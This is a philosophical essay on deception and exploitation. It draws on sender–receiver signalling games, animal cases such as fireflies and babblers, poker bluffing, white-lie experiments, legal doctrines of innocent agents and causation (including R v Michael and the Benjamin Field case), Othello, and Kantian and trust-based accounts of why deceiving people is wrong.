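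Skyrms holds that a signal misinforms if it makes the true state seem less likely or a false one more likely. Such a signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically and benefit from it at the receiver's expense. The amphibious female's signal meets these conditions. It raises the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2, and she benefits at the male's expense.

But the male loses only by comparison with knowing the truth. With no signals, his best choice would be to go to the water every time, which would bring him an average of about 6.7. With the signals he averages about 8.7. Like B under the harsh contract, he is better off than with no arrangement but worse off than he might have been.

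Whether the sender gains also depends on what her payoff is compared with. In another of Fallis and Lewis's games, a misleading signal gets the sender a payoff of 4, when she would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth. Skyrms would say she benefits. However, an uninformative signal would have got her 12, so she may be misleading him by mistake.

They also deny that the male in the first game has been misled. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you turn over the third cup and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under the first cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even if it is under the second. Nobody would say that the empty cup misled you. The shared signal likewise rules out an aquatic female and leaves the other two types equally likely. On Fallis and Lewis's account, a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

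This correction seems right about the cups, but it causes a problem with fireflies. Once *Photinus* males have adjusted to the presence of predatory *Photuris* females, they can infer from a flash that a female of one species or the other is nearby, but the flash doesn't change the relative probability they assign to each. Their probabilities become more accurate, so Fallis and Lewis have to say that the predator isn't deceiving them. Birch counts this against their account, since biologists treat the firefly as a central example of deception.

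Skyrms used a variant of the game to argue, against Immanuel Kant, that universal deception is possible and can even be stable. Fallis and Lewis reply that every signal in the variant rules out only false possibilities, so none is deceptive. But *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games*, a 2015 paper by Manolo Martínez, presents games in which deceptive signals can be as frequent as you like and receivers still get information. This limits the argument that a kind of deception needs general honesty to survive, because receivers have no reason to ignore signals if they still do better by listening to them.

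### Deceiving a fledgling for its own good

Birch thinks deception can help the receiver even among animals. His example is the southern pied babbler, a bird whose adults give a "purr call" when they bring food to the nest. By 14 days old, the nestlings have learned to connect the call with food. Soon after the young leave the nest, adults also purr just after an alarm call, when they have no food. The fledglings move towards the adult and away from the predator.

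Birch calls this deception because the fledgling is responding to the prospect of food. Approaching a purring adult has brought it food in the past, and the call makes food seem likely now. Escaping from predators has played no part in its learning. He describes deception in general as "strategic exploitation" of a receiver. The sender draws out a response that benefits the receiver in some other situation, by making that situation seem more likely. The response must also help explain why the sender's strategy has lasted. Deception requires neither a gain for the sender nor a loss for the receiver. The pensioner's case fits this pattern, since moving her money would have been sensible if there had been a hacker.

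Someone could object that the purr call just means "come here". Adults also use it when leading fledglings from one feeding site to another, and if coming when called had been useful in all these situations, there would be no deception. Two findings give Birch's reading some support. Hungry nestlings respond to the call more than well-fed ones, and nestlings learn to associate the call with food faster if researchers play recordings of it whenever an adult brings food. These findings link the call to food, but they don't show that fledglings take it to mean food every time.

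Birch claims only that the babblers' deception is cooperative. It would be altruistic, in the biological sense, if calling reduced the adult's own chances of surviving or breeding, perhaps by attracting the predator, but nobody has measured whether it does. The babblers are the only convincing example of cooperative deception he has found. He suspects that such cases are rare because the deceiver has to know more than the receiver about both the situation and the best way to respond to it. Adults have this advantage over inexperienced young. Doctors who give placebos and parents who tell white lies usually believe they have it too, though a patient or an older child may know more than they think.

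### Deception as part of a fair arrangement

In *Deception as cooperation*, Martínez objects to judging signals one at a time. He treats the sender and receiver as joint managers of a communication channel. They settle on a code, which is the whole pattern that links states of the world to signals and signals to acts. When their interests differ, no code can give both everything they want, but some codes divide the losses fairly.

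The table gives the average payoffs in the mating game under four arrangements, calculated from the payoffs above.

| Arrangement | Females' average | Males' average |
|---|---|---|
| No signals | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Code that is best for males | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| Halfway code | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| Code that is best for females | 10.0 | 8.7 |

Under the halfway code, each side gives up half of what it would lose under the other side's preferred code. One version has a signal for each mating place, and the male always goes to the place signalled. Terrestrial females signal "beach" seven times in ten and "land" otherwise. Amphibious females signal "beach" three times in ten and "water" otherwise, and aquatic females always signal "water". When an amphibious female signals "beach", the male's probability that she is amphibious falls from 33% to 30%. This moves him further from the truth, even by Fallis and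 Lewis's standard. She gains and he loses, so Skyrms would call the signal deceptive. Yet it belongs to a code that fair-minded designers might have chosen for both sides. Martínez concludes that if the sender is manipulating the receiver here, the receiver must be manipulating the sender just as much.

Martínez is right that a deceptive act can belong to a fair practice. In some haggling, for example, the seller overstates his lowest price, the buyer understates her highest, and both expect it. But the halfway code is not an equilibrium, as he acknowledges, because an amphibious female would do better by signalling "beach" every time. A fair division of deception therefore needs something to sustain it, such as rules, habits or a commitment between the parties.

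Poker has such rules. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and a player may bet another $100. She is equally likely to have a strong hand, which will win, or a weak one, which will lose. She bets on every strong hand and half of her weak ones, so one bet in three is a bluff. If her opponent folds, he wins and loses nothing more. If he calls, he wins $200 one time in three and loses $100 two times in three, which averages to zero. So he can't profit from knowing how often she bluffs, even if he knows it exactly.

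When she bluffs, her bet lowers the probability that her hand is weak from 1/2 to 1/3, so it moves him away from the truth. As Fallis and Lewis note, a bet can be deceptive without convincing an opponent, as long as it creates enough doubt to make him fold. If he folds, he chooses to for a reason she gave him, he would have called if he had seen her cards, and she takes the pot. All five conditions for making use of someone's agency then hold, and he loses money.

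A poker player who folds to a bluff may be annoyed with himself, but he has no complaint against the woman who bluffed him. Both agreed to a game that allows bluffing, and he may bluff her on the next hand. She exploits his caution only in the sense that a chess player exploits a badly placed bishop. He would have a complaint if she had marked the cards. He might also have one if she were a professional and he were a drunk beginner whom she had talked into playing for his rent. Her bluffs would still be within the rules, but she would have taken unfair advantage of him by getting him to play.

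### Experiments on helpful lies

Erat and Gneezy tested whether people will tell a lie that benefits everyone. *Who never tells a lie?* (Vanberg, 2015) describes their design. The experimenters told one participant, the sender, that a die had come up 2. The sender then sent another participant, the receiver, a message of the form "The number rolled was X", and the receiver picked a number from 1 to 6. Both got $20 if the receiver picked 2 and $30 otherwise, but only the sender knew these amounts.

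In an experiment by Erat and Gneezy, senders who expected the receiver to believe their message could earn each of them an extra $10 by lying, but 35% told the truth. Erat and Gneezy concluded that many people dislike lying regardless of its consequences. In another version, where the lie cost the sender a little and helped the receiver much more, some participants were still willing to lie.

Vanberg doubts the conclusion about the truth-tellers. The receiver had no particular reason to follow the message, since for all he knew the sender's interests were opposed to his. A sender who expected this distrust might have told the truth to make the receiver pick a wrong number. Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra Garcia also accept that some senders may tell the truth because they don't expect receivers to follow it. Such a sender is in Pavel's position on the train to Pinsk, except that he wants both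 himself and the receiver to profit.

In his own experiment, Vanberg made it common knowledge that both players would always get the same amount. Thirty-six students in Germany played in fixed pairs for eight rounds, swapping the roles of sender and receiver halfway through. In some rounds, a correct guess earned each player 12 euros and a wrong one 6, and in the others the amounts were reversed. Only the sender knew which payoffs applied. Vanberg found no evidence that anyone avoided lying just because it was lying. In another version, receivers could first say whether they would follow the message, and no sender told the truth when a lie would pay both players more.

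This makes confusion a likely explanation for much of the 35%, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Vanberg had called the pairs "teams", which may have made a false message feel more like a move in a game than a lie. *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* also lists two sender–receiver studies with conflicting results. Cappelen and colleagues (2013) found an aversion to such lies, while Lightle (2013) did not.

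In experiments that Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer published in 2014, participants judged people who told lies that helped someone else to be more moral than people who told the truth for selfish reasons. In 2015, they reported that helpful lies made others more willing to pass money to the liar in a trust game, where the first player hands over money and hopes to get some back. The lies increased trust in the liar's good will but reduced trust in the liar's honesty. Participants could see who had gained from the lie, but people who are deceived in ordinary life often can't.

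Whether such lies are exploitative depends more on what happens to the receivers than on how many people tell them. In Erat and Gneezy's game, a receiver who believes a false message earns $30, while one who believes a true message earns $20. The sender uses the receiver's choice, since nobody gets the extra money unless the receiver picks a wrong number. But both get the same amount, and it is hard to see what is unfair about that.

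### Three ways to understand the claim

Not all deception is exploitation, because exploitation requires an unfair gain. The hungry man who gives up the last sandwich gains nothing, whether or not he should have told his friend the truth. The bluffer gains at her opponent's expense, but fairly. One could object that deceivers always treat the people they deceive unfairly, by deciding for them what they will know. That may help explain why benevolent deception can be wrong, but it doesn't show that the deceiver gains. To maintain that all deception is exploitation, one would have to deny that the hungry man and the bluffer deceive anyone.

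A more modest claim is that deception is typically exploitative. Artiga and Paternotte explain why this might be so. False information usually leads to worse decisions, and a behaviour usually lasts because it benefits whoever engages in it. Where both are true, deceivers will tend to gain and their victims to lose. This is plausible for animals, among which Birch found only one clear exception. It is less certain for people, who often tell white lies. The experiments don't show how common each kind of lie is, because the experimenters decided which lies would benefit the liar.

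We can also drop any claim about benefit and say only that a deceiver uses the dupe's agency. This is close to Birch's sense of "exploitation", and it is all that the five conditions require. They apply to the husband as well as the thief, provided we describe the dupe's action in the way that moved her to do it. The wife would happily have gone to a party, but she wouldn't have set out for a quiet dinner if she had known there wasn't one. Her husband wanted her to go and got her there through her own choice, so she served his end, even though he was doing it for her.

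Umbres's account works best on this last reading, because the fool's errand doesn't always leave the novice worse off. But then calling a deception exploitative is no longer enough to condemn anyone. Whether the builders gained unfairly from the novice again depends on what his situation is compared with. A novice who earns a place in the team by looking for a left-handed screwdriver is better off than if the others had ignored him, but worse off than if they had welcomed him without the prank.

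## Who is responsible for what a deceived person does

Deceived people sometimes do damage. Suppose a man leaving a restaurant points to someone else's expensive coat and asks the waiter for "my coat". The waiter gives it to him, and the man walks out wearing it. Hardly anyone would call the waiter a thief.

### Innocent agents

Criminal lawyers call the waiter an innocent agent, a blameless person through whom someone else commits a crime. The man is guilty of theft, just as if he had taken the coat off the peg himself.

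This doctrine qualifies a general rule about causation. In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the chain of causation between the first person's act and the harm that follows. If a man lends his neighbour a ladder and the neighbour burgles a house with it, the neighbour caused the loss. The lender may be guilty as an accomplice if he knew the plan, but only because the neighbour committed a crime. The waiter committed no crime, so the man in the restaurant can't be his accomplice. He is guilty because the waiter's choice was uninformed and so didn't break the chain.

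In *R v Michael* (1840), an English court applied the doctrine to a plan that went wrong. Catherine Michael wanted to kill her nine-month-old son, George. She gave his nurse, Sarah Stephens, about an ounce of laudanum, a preparation of opium, and told her it was medicine. Stephens was to give him a teaspoonful every night. Stephens decided that he didn't need medicine and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where another child found it and gave some to George, who died.

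The court rejected Michael's argument that the other child had caused the death. According to Legum's *R. v. Michael 173 ER 867*, a summary for law students, the child was an involuntary agent, so it was as though the mother had given the poison herself. LexPlug's *People v. Acosta*, a mistitled summary of the same case, states more generally that someone who sets events in motion intending to cause a death is guilty of murder if an innocent or unconscious agent finally causes it.

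If Stephens had followed her instructions, Michael would have used her agency as the five conditions define it. But Stephens never gave the dose, and Michael had no plans for the other child. The verdict is easier to explain as a case where nobody broke the chain of causation than as one where Michael acted through that child. The child could not make an informed choice about laudanum. Stephens chose to leave the bottle within reach, but she thought it held medicine, and she would presumably have put a bottle of poison somewhere safer. The term "innocent agent" therefore covers both people whose choices a criminal exploits and people who just happen to complete the harm.

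### Iago and Othello

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago convinces the general Othello that his wife, Desdemona, is sleeping with his lieutenant, Cassio. He drops hints, plants Desdemona's handkerchief in Cassio's room and lets Othello draw the conclusion. When Othello asks for poison, Iago advises him to strangle her in her bed instead, and Othello smothers her.

All five conditions hold. Iago wants to ruin Othello, and Othello kills Desdemona for reasons Iago gave him. Othello would not have killed her if he had known the truth. But he is still guilty of murder, because even if his wife had been unfaithful, that would not have entitled him to kill her.

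This suggests that we can test whether a deception excuses what the dupe does by asking whether the action would have been wrong if everything the dupe believed had been true.

| Person deceived | What they believe they are doing | Wrong if the belief were true? | What they are actually doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The waiter | Giving a customer his own coat | No | Giving a thief another customer's coat |
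| Stephens, if she had given the dose | Giving a baby medicine | No | Giving a baby poison |
| Othello | Killing an unfaithful wife | Yes | Killing a faithful wife |
| A participant in Milgram's studies | Giving electric shocks to a protesting volunteer | Yes, most people would say | Pressing a switch that hurts nobody |

In the imagined version of her case, Stephens would have done great harm without meaning to do any. Milgram's participants, by contrast, did no harm to the supposed volunteer but showed that they were willing to. In both cases, deception hid from people what they were actually doing.

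A lie can excuse the deceived person even when it supplies only a false reason for the action and doesn't hide the action's nature. If Iago had convinced Othello that a man was about to stab him, and Othello had killed the man in self-defence, the lie would have concerned only Othello's reason. English courts judge a claim of self-defence on the facts as the defendant honestly believed them to be, so Othello might have had a defence.

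Othello's guilt doesn't reduce Iago's. The philosopher Derk Pereboom imagines neuroscientists who control a man called Plum from moment to moment so that he murders a woman for selfish reasons. Plum endorses his desire to kill her and could have responded to different reasons, but Pereboom thinks the manipulation removes his responsibility. Michael McKenna replies that someone who meets every plausible condition for being responsible is responsible, even if a manipulator arranged it. *Socializing Responsibility* (2018) sets out this reply and points out that the manipulator may be responsible too, and that neither person's responsibility need reduce the other's. Iago had much less control over Othello than the neuroscientists have over Plum, so it is easier to hold Othello fully responsible.

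*Socializing Responsibility* also suggests that Plum and the neuroscientists might together form a single agent. This idea could be useful if each scientist handled so little information that none of them understood the murder. It adds little to an account of ordinary deception, because the deceiver understands what is happening. Treating the waiter and the thief as one agent would make it harder to say that the waiter did nothing wrong.

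### A choice made without knowing someone's intentions

A court that excuses the waiter has to decide how much a person must know for a choice to count as informed. Othello lacked a fact that would have changed his mind, but he knew he was killing his wife. If an informed choice required knowing every fact that would have changed the person's mind, almost everyone who acts on a deception would be an innocent agent, including Othello.

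The British courts faced this problem in the case of Benjamin Field, whom a jury convicted in 2019 of murdering Peter Farquhar, a 69-year-old retired teacher and lecturer. Farquhar believed they were in a loving relationship and had changed his will in Field's favour. He died at home in October 2015 after consuming whisky and Dalmane, a sedative he took for insomnia. According to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), the prosecution argued that Field gave Farquhar whisky and encouraged him to drink it while hiding his true intention, so that Farquhar would seem to have drunk himself to death. Field denied intending to kill him.

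Field's lawyers argued that deceiving someone into a fatal act could be murder only if the deception concerned the nature of the act, not the deceiver's intention. The trial judge disagreed and, according to Solicitors Journal's *Benjamin Field murder conviction quashed*, told the jury that Farquhar's drinking could count as a cause of death for which Field was responsible, unless Farquhar drank knowing that Field intended to kill him. The Court of Appeal upheld this in 2021, reasoning that Field's hidden intention had changed the nature of what Farquhar was doing.

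In 2026 the Court of Appeal reconsidered the case and quashed Field's conviction. It relied on a 2007 House of Lords decision about a man who prepared a syringe of heroin for someone who then injected himself and died. The Court of Appeal (2026) summarised that decision as holding that a victim's act breaks the chain of causation only if it is free, deliberate and informed. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal. Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case* reports the court's reasoning that a decision to drink alcohol or take a drug is not uninformed merely because the supplier secretly intends it to cause death. Field now faces a retrial.

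On the prosecution's account, Field used Farquhar's agency in the sense of the five conditions. He wanted Farquhar to die, which depended on Farquhar drinking the whisky, and Farquhar would have refused it if he had known Field's intention. But a hidden intention is not enough to make the supplier the legal cause of what the drinker does, so one can exploit a person's choice without legally causing it.

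The Supreme Court's rule avoids some strange results. Suppose a barman serves a customer his usual whisky while hoping that he will drink himself to death, and one night he does. If the customer's choice counted as uninformed because he didn't know about this hope, the barman might be a murderer, although an indifferent barman who poured the same drinks would not be. This argument for the rule is weaker when the two people are partners. Someone drinking at home may rely on their partner to notice when they have had too much and call for help, so the partner's intentions affect how dangerous the drink is.

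The word "merely" matters here because a drinker might also not know what is in the glass. The Supreme Court recorded that Field had repeatedly drugged Farquhar in secret during 2015. A man who drinks whisky without knowing that someone has put a sedative in it is mistaken about what he is swallowing, as the waiter is mistaken about whose coat he is holding. Hits Radio's *Benjamin Field to face retrial for murder of Peter Farquhar* notes that the prosecution had also alleged that Field might have smothered Farquhar. If Field did, whether Farquhar chose to drink would hardly matter.

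Legal writers had already complained that the test was unclear. *The Doctrine of Causation* criticises the 2021 ruling for treating a voluntary decision to drink whisky as involuntary, and argues that courts fall back on moral judgements about who deserves to be liable. It also finds the test inconsistently applied in *Wallace, R v*, where a woman had thrown acid over Mark van Dongen. The attack left him paralysed and in unbearable pain, and doctors in Belgium lawfully ended his life at his request. The trial judge thought his request and the doctors' actions broke the chain of causation, but the Court of Appeal held that a jury should decide. The difficulty in this case, which involved no deception, was whether a choice can be free when someone else has made the alternative unbearable.

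### From orders to tricks

A court's decision about whom to punish doesn't settle whose action the dupe's action is. Lusson's notion of vicarious action offers one answer for people who follow orders. An action is vicarious when someone does it in response to another person's demand and the other person's purposes explain it. If a soldier digs a trench across a field because an officer told him to, the officer's plans explain why the trench is there, even if the soldier doesn't know what it is for.

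Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, gives a more everyday example in which a colleague phones and asks him to find a document in their office, directing him to the filing cabinet, then the bookshelf and then her desk. Story argues that he takes on her intentions without deciding separately whether to adopt each one, so their agency becomes intertwined. He also mentions Matthew Hanser's view that someone who obeys a command acts for whatever ends the commander had in mind, even without knowing them.

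The fool's errand seems to fit, because when the master sends the novice to look for a left-handed screwdriver, the master's wish for a laugh explains the search. But if Hanser's view applies here, the novice is searching for the sake of making people laugh at him, which isn't how he would describe it. He was willing to serve the master's purposes without knowing them only because he assumed they were of a certain kind, such as getting the building finished. One could save Hanser's view by limiting it to ends that the person obeying has at least implicitly agreed to serve. The novice's search would then be vicarious in Lusson's sense, because the master's purposes explain it, but the novice wouldn't be acting for the sake of those purposes.

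The pensioner's case is less like following an order. She moved her savings because the caller told her to, but she was trying to protect her own money and would have stopped if she had thought the transfer served only his purposes. A soldier who learns that the trench is part of a diversion can keep digging, but the pensioner couldn't learn what the transfer was for and carry on unless she no longer cared about her savings.

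Many tricks involve no demand. The builders didn't tell Umbres to ask around about Uncle Toma, and the warehouse thief never spoke to the guard while his accomplice was imitating the boiler. Vicarious action therefore covers tricks that work through a request, but not those in which the deceiver predicts what the dupe will decide. It also doesn't settle who is to blame. A soldier who shoots prisoners on an officer's orders acts vicariously but is still responsible for shooting them.

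### Kant's liar

Immanuel Kant gave liars far more responsibility than any of these accounts would. In *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*, he considers a man who has taken in a neighbour fleeing from a murderer. Kant thought that the host must not lie when the murderer comes to the door and asks where the neighbour is. If the host tells the truth and the murderer kills the neighbour, Kant held that an accident caused the harm, because the host was not free to say anything else. But the host might lie and say that the neighbour is out when, unknown to the host, the neighbour has slipped away. If the murderer then leaves, meets the neighbour in the street and kills him, Kant held the host responsible for the death, "however unforeseen" it was.

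Alegría Polo (2025), in *The Liar, the Joker, and the Killer*, finds this inconsistent. The meeting in the street was as accidental as the discovery in the house would have been, and an honest answer also helps the murderer look in the right place. He suggests that Kant's distinction makes more sense in light of Hannah Arendt's view that a truth-teller describes the world as it is while a liar tries to change it. The murderer was already looking in the house, but only the lie sent him back to the street.

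It is reasonable to hold liars responsible for harms that their falsehoods made more likely, but not for every harm that followed. Suppose Anna wants to travel alone and tells a friend that the train is cancelled. The friend takes a bus instead, and it crashes. She would have been safe without the lie, but the lie did not make the bus more dangerous, so the crash was bad luck. Now suppose Anna tells her friend that a bridge is sound, knowing it is not, and the friend falls through. This lie made the fall more likely because it led her to trust an unsafe bridge.

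The rule about informed choices supports a weaker version of Kant's contrast. Someone who truthfully warns a skater that the ice is thin can say that she chose the risk if she skates anyway. Someone who told her that the ice was thick can't make this excuse, because his lie kept her from making an informed choice. But telling the truth doesn't always free the speaker of responsibility. A person who truthfully tells a murderer where to find his victim, hoping that he will kill him, is still an accomplice.

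Alegría Polo then changes the story so that the murderer isn't deceived. A cartel boss has sent him to kill an acquaintance whom he would rather spare. He knocks on the door hoping the host will lie, pretends to believe the lie and leaves. Then he runs into the victim in the street. The murderer can't let him go without openly defying the boss, so he kills him. The host, the victim and the killer all tried to prevent the death, but their combined actions caused it. Alegría Polo calls the death an aggregate effect and attributes it to a collective agency distinct from that of any individual. He doesn't excuse the killer or the boss, but he thinks blaming individuals misses the political side of lying, which can change the setting in which everyone else acts.

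His example of a dinner party shows how a lie can do this without deceiving anyone. The food is awful and everybody knows it, but when a guest calls it delicious, it becomes awkward for anyone else to complain. The lie may therefore lead someone who wanted to embarrass the host to stay quiet.

The collective agent is harder to accept. If two pedestrians step the same way to avoid each other and collide, their two choices explain the collision, although neither wanted it. Likewise, what each person did, together with the killer's fear of his boss, explains the killing in the street. No one could ask the supposed collective agent to justify itself, so it would lack the accountability that Enfield counts as part of agency. Alegría Polo's account describes how lies change social situations more convincingly than it explains who is responsible for the results.

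### What the dupe answers for

A deceived person who is innocent of the deceiver's crime may still have been careless. How careful people should be depends partly on whose interests are at stake. A pensioner who believes a fraudulent caller and moves her own money has mostly harmed herself, and blaming her makes that harm worse. If she is also the treasurer of a bowls club and moves its savings without ringing the bank to check, the members have a fair complaint against both her and the caller.

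In Story's example, Marianne takes an acquaintance, Willoughby, to her friend Elinor's party, knowing he is a bit of a scoundrel. Without her knowledge, he steals some of Elinor's electronics. Story thinks Marianne is more to blame than she would have been if Willoughby had behaved himself. Story calls this interpersonal moral luck, in which other people's morally significant actions change a person's moral standing in ways they can't control. One could object that the theft only revealed how reckless Marianne was to bring him, and that she would have been just as reckless if he had stolen nothing. Even so, Elinor could reasonably expect more from her after the theft, such as help getting the electronics back.

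Story argues that if Marianne had caught Willoughby in the act, she could have demanded that he stop with more authority than another guest could, because he was damaging her moral standing as well as robbing Elinor. Deceived people often have a similar complaint. A courier who unknowingly delivers stolen goods may lose no money, but the thief has involved him in a crime he would have wanted no part in.

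Wilful blindness weakens this complaint. Someone is wilfully blind when they suspect the truth and avoid finding out so that they can say they didn't know. Suppose a stranger offers the courier £500 to take a parcel across town and tells him not to look inside. If he guesses that the goods are stolen and decides not to ask, courts in many countries may treat him as though he had known. If he would have taken the job even if he had known, he isn't a dupe, because one of the five conditions is that he would refuse if he knew. If he would have refused, and didn't ask because he wanted to avoid having to refuse, he helped to deceive himself.

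Emilia, Iago's wife and Desdemona's attendant, is harder to judge. Iago has often asked her to steal Desdemona's handkerchief, and when Desdemona drops it, Emilia picks it up and gives it to him. He won't tell her why he wants it when she asks. She knows how much Desdemona values it, and she later denies knowing where it is. She has no reason to expect a murder, so she isn't wilfully blind to one, but she is responsible for not returning the handkerchief and for lying about it. Acting for someone whose purposes are hidden is morally risky, as Story says of commands.

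A dupe can also feel regret without having done anything wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander would not, which Williams called agent-regret, and people would think less of him if he didn't. If Stephens had given George the laudanum every night as his mother asked, nobody could fairly have blamed her for his death, but she would have had to live with having poisoned him. Knowing that it was Michael's doing would probably not have comforted her much.

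Once a deceived person learns the truth, they are responsible for how they respond to it. The waiter who finds out about the coat can describe the thief to its owner, and if he keeps quiet to avoid trouble, he can't blame the thief for his silence. When Emilia realises what Iago did with the handkerchief, she tells everyone in the room, although he orders her to be quiet and draws his sword.

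## Why using people by deceiving them is wrong

The waiter who handed a thief someone else's coat lost nothing himself, but he may still feel that the thief wronged him. He could complain that the thief gave him no chance to refuse, abused his trust, or left him believing something false. Philosophers have used each of these complaints to explain why deception is wrong. Another explanation concerns deceivers who want power over the people they deceive.

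### What a dupe cannot agree to

Immanuel Kant held that people must treat humanity "always as an end and never as a means only". By humanity he meant the capacity to choose one's ends through reason. Using people as means is often harmless, as when a diner asks a neighbour for the salt, so a Kantian has to explain why a deceiver's use of someone is different. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, starts from Kant's remark that the victim of a false promise "cannot possibly assent" to it. Her argument has roughly these steps:

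1. It is wrong to treat someone merely as a means.
2. You treat someone merely as a means if you need them to contribute to your end, but act in a way that they can't agree to or that keeps them from choosing whether to contribute.
3. People can agree to what you are doing only if they know about it and have some power to stop it.
4. People you are deceiving don't know what you are doing.

It follows that deceiving people to get their help treats them merely as means.

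Korsgaard stresses that the dupe *cannot* agree, whatever they would have said if asked. Suppose a man asks to borrow money and promises to repay it next week. The lender knows he won't, but she wants him to have the money and hands it over. She is giving him a present, or pretending to believe him, but she isn't accepting his promise, because nobody can accept a promise they know to be false.

The argument therefore covers some deceived people who would have helped anyway. One is the donor who gave ten pounds to a man pretending to have lost his train ticket, but would have given it without the story. The donor never had the chance to decide whether to give the money to someone who had lost no ticket. For Korsgaard, this is enough to wrong him, even if he wouldn't have minded. She notes that Onora O'Neill had reached a similar conclusion in "Between Consenting Adults" (1985).

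One difficulty for this argument is that people often contribute to ends they know nothing about. A florist who sells a man roses doesn't know they are for his mistress, and might have refused if she had known. It would be strange to say he treated her merely as a means by keeping quiet. A Kantian can reply that florists choose to sell flowers without asking what they are for, so this one decided to contribute to whatever the customer had in mind. But if he had told her the roses were for his mother's grave, she would have decided to contribute to an end that didn't exist.

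The argument also seems to condemn too much. Korsgaard accepts that, on Kant's view, even tidying up an anecdote to get the right reaction fails to respect the listener's reason. A poker bluff works only while the opponent doesn't know it is a bluff, so he can't agree to it when it happens. He did agree earlier to play a game that allows bluffing, but Korsgaard doubts that people can agree in advance to be deceived. In her example, a patient can tell a doctor not to reveal a fatal illness, even if asked, but if the patient then asks, he can't be sure the answer is true. Poker players can't be sure either, but bluffs still work on them because a bluff only needs to create doubt. So people can agree to a practice in which others will sometimes deceive them, and a Kantian needn't object to poker.

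### The murderer at the door

According to *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (Timmermann, 2025), Kant's essay about the murderer at the door has put more students off his moral theory than anything else he wrote. The writer Benjamin Constant had argued that nobody owes the truth to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Kant replied that even then the victim's host must not lie. If deceiving people is wrong because they can't agree to it, Kant seems to have been right. A host who gives the murderer a false reason to leave makes use of the murderer's agency, just as the fraudulent caller made use of the pensioner's.

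To find a way to permit lying to the murderer, Korsgaard turns to another version of Kant's principle, which tells people to act only on rules they could will everyone to follow. She takes this to exclude methods that would stop working if everyone used them. If everyone made false promises to get money, nobody would lend any. But a lie to the murderer would work even if everyone in the host's position told it, because the murderer hides what he has come to do and assumes the host takes him for an ordinary visitor.

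This makes the host's right to lie depend on the murderer's deceit. Korsgaard accepts that if the murderer announces that he has come to kill, the host may refuse to answer but may not lie unless the murderer forces an answer out of him. That is hard to believe, because a refusal would tell the murderer where to look, and the victim is in the same danger whether the murderer announces his purpose or hides it.

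In other cases the argument allows too much. Korsgaard imagines a philanthropist who pretends to be taking a survey so that he can find suitable people to give money to. Someone who sees through the pretence could lie to get some of the money, and Korsgaard concedes that her argument doesn't rule this out. She thinks it would be better to tell the philanthropist that his method is sneaky.

Her other suggestion is more promising. She borrows the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of having one set of principles for ideal conditions and another for actual ones. If everyone behaved well, nobody would deceive anyone. When someone has to deal with evil, that ideal becomes a goal to work towards, but their actions must still pass the less strict test of whether everyone could act in the same way. Kant took a similar view of war, since he hoped for lasting peace but didn't expect countries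 to let their enemies overrun them in the meantime. The host also has positive reasons to lie, because he should help his friend and, out of self-respect, shouldn't let a murderer use his honesty as a tool.

On this view, the host is right to lie, but the lie is regrettable. Many people feel uneasy about lies they think they were right to tell, but it isn't obvious that the host owes this murderer any regret. One could say instead that nobody is entitled to decide freely whether to go on with a murder, so the host takes away no choice the murderer had a right to make. This answer applies to the frank murderer as well as the sly one. The pensioner, by contrast, was entitled to decide what to do with her savings.

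The duty not to lie is distinct from the duty not to deceive. In his essay, Kant forbids people to assert what they don't believe. A host who truthfully tells the murderer that he saw his friend at the market an hour ago doesn't lie, even if the murderer then goes to look there. In his lectures, Kant allowed a person to pack a suitcase so that onlookers would wrongly expect a journey, because packing isn't a statement to anyone.

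Korsgaard's argument about using people applies to all deception, since a murderer misled by a true statement can't agree to what is happening either. The argument therefore can't explain why Kant thought lies in particular were always forbidden. The exploitation account needs only the duty not to deceive, since the warehouse thief's accomplice used the guard by imitating the boiler, without saying a word to him.

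### Inviting trust

Lies may still involve a wrong of their own. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, argues that when we tell people something, we invite them to trust us. Suppose a man needs to know the time and a woman tells him it is noon. She has no reason to take offence if he doubts her watch, but he slights her if he gives her word no weight at all. A passer-by who overheard her and took no notice would not slight her, Hinchman explains, because she invited only the man to trust her. If he accepts the invitation, she becomes partly responsible for his belief, and he can ask her for reasons if somebody challenges it.

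A liar invites trust without intending to honour it. Simpson (1992), in *Lying, Liars and Language*, defines lying as intentional untruthfulness combined with an insincere appeal to trust. Lying is therefore wrong if it is wrong to get people to depend on you by taking on a responsibility you don't mean to meet. Few people would deny that premise, which also explains why false promises are wrong.

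This account explains why being lied to can feel personal. Hinchman's *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?* takes up Paul Faulkner's point that a trusting listener relies on the speaker's attitude to being relied on. A listener who discovers a lie therefore learns something about how the speaker regards him, as well as that he was wrong about the facts.

People can also exploit trust without inviting it. In one of Hinchman's examples, Stephen thinks Anna was cruel to her mother, but he knows that telling her so would start a row. Instead he muses, as if to himself, that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel. He hopes she will believe it because she trusts him, but he hasn't given her the right to demand his reasons.

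Stephen is sincere, but a swindler could use the same method. He might sit on a train and pretend to tell someone on the phone that a share is about to double in price, so that the man beside him buys some. The man would have just as much reason to feel used as if the swindler had spoken to him directly, though less reason to feel betrayed, because nobody asked him to believe anything.

Deceiving a stranger can betray trust, because an invitation can create trust between people who have never met, as the fraudulent caller's did. Hinchman points out that we can even invite trust from someone who is certain to refuse it. Enemies are a harder case, but Faulkner (2008) argues that even people who know they are not cooperating must presume cooperation to understand each other. In an example he adapts from Grice, a man says "You're a fine friend" to someone who has passed his secret to a business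 rival. The listener can recognise the irony only by presuming that the speaker is still trying to tell him something.

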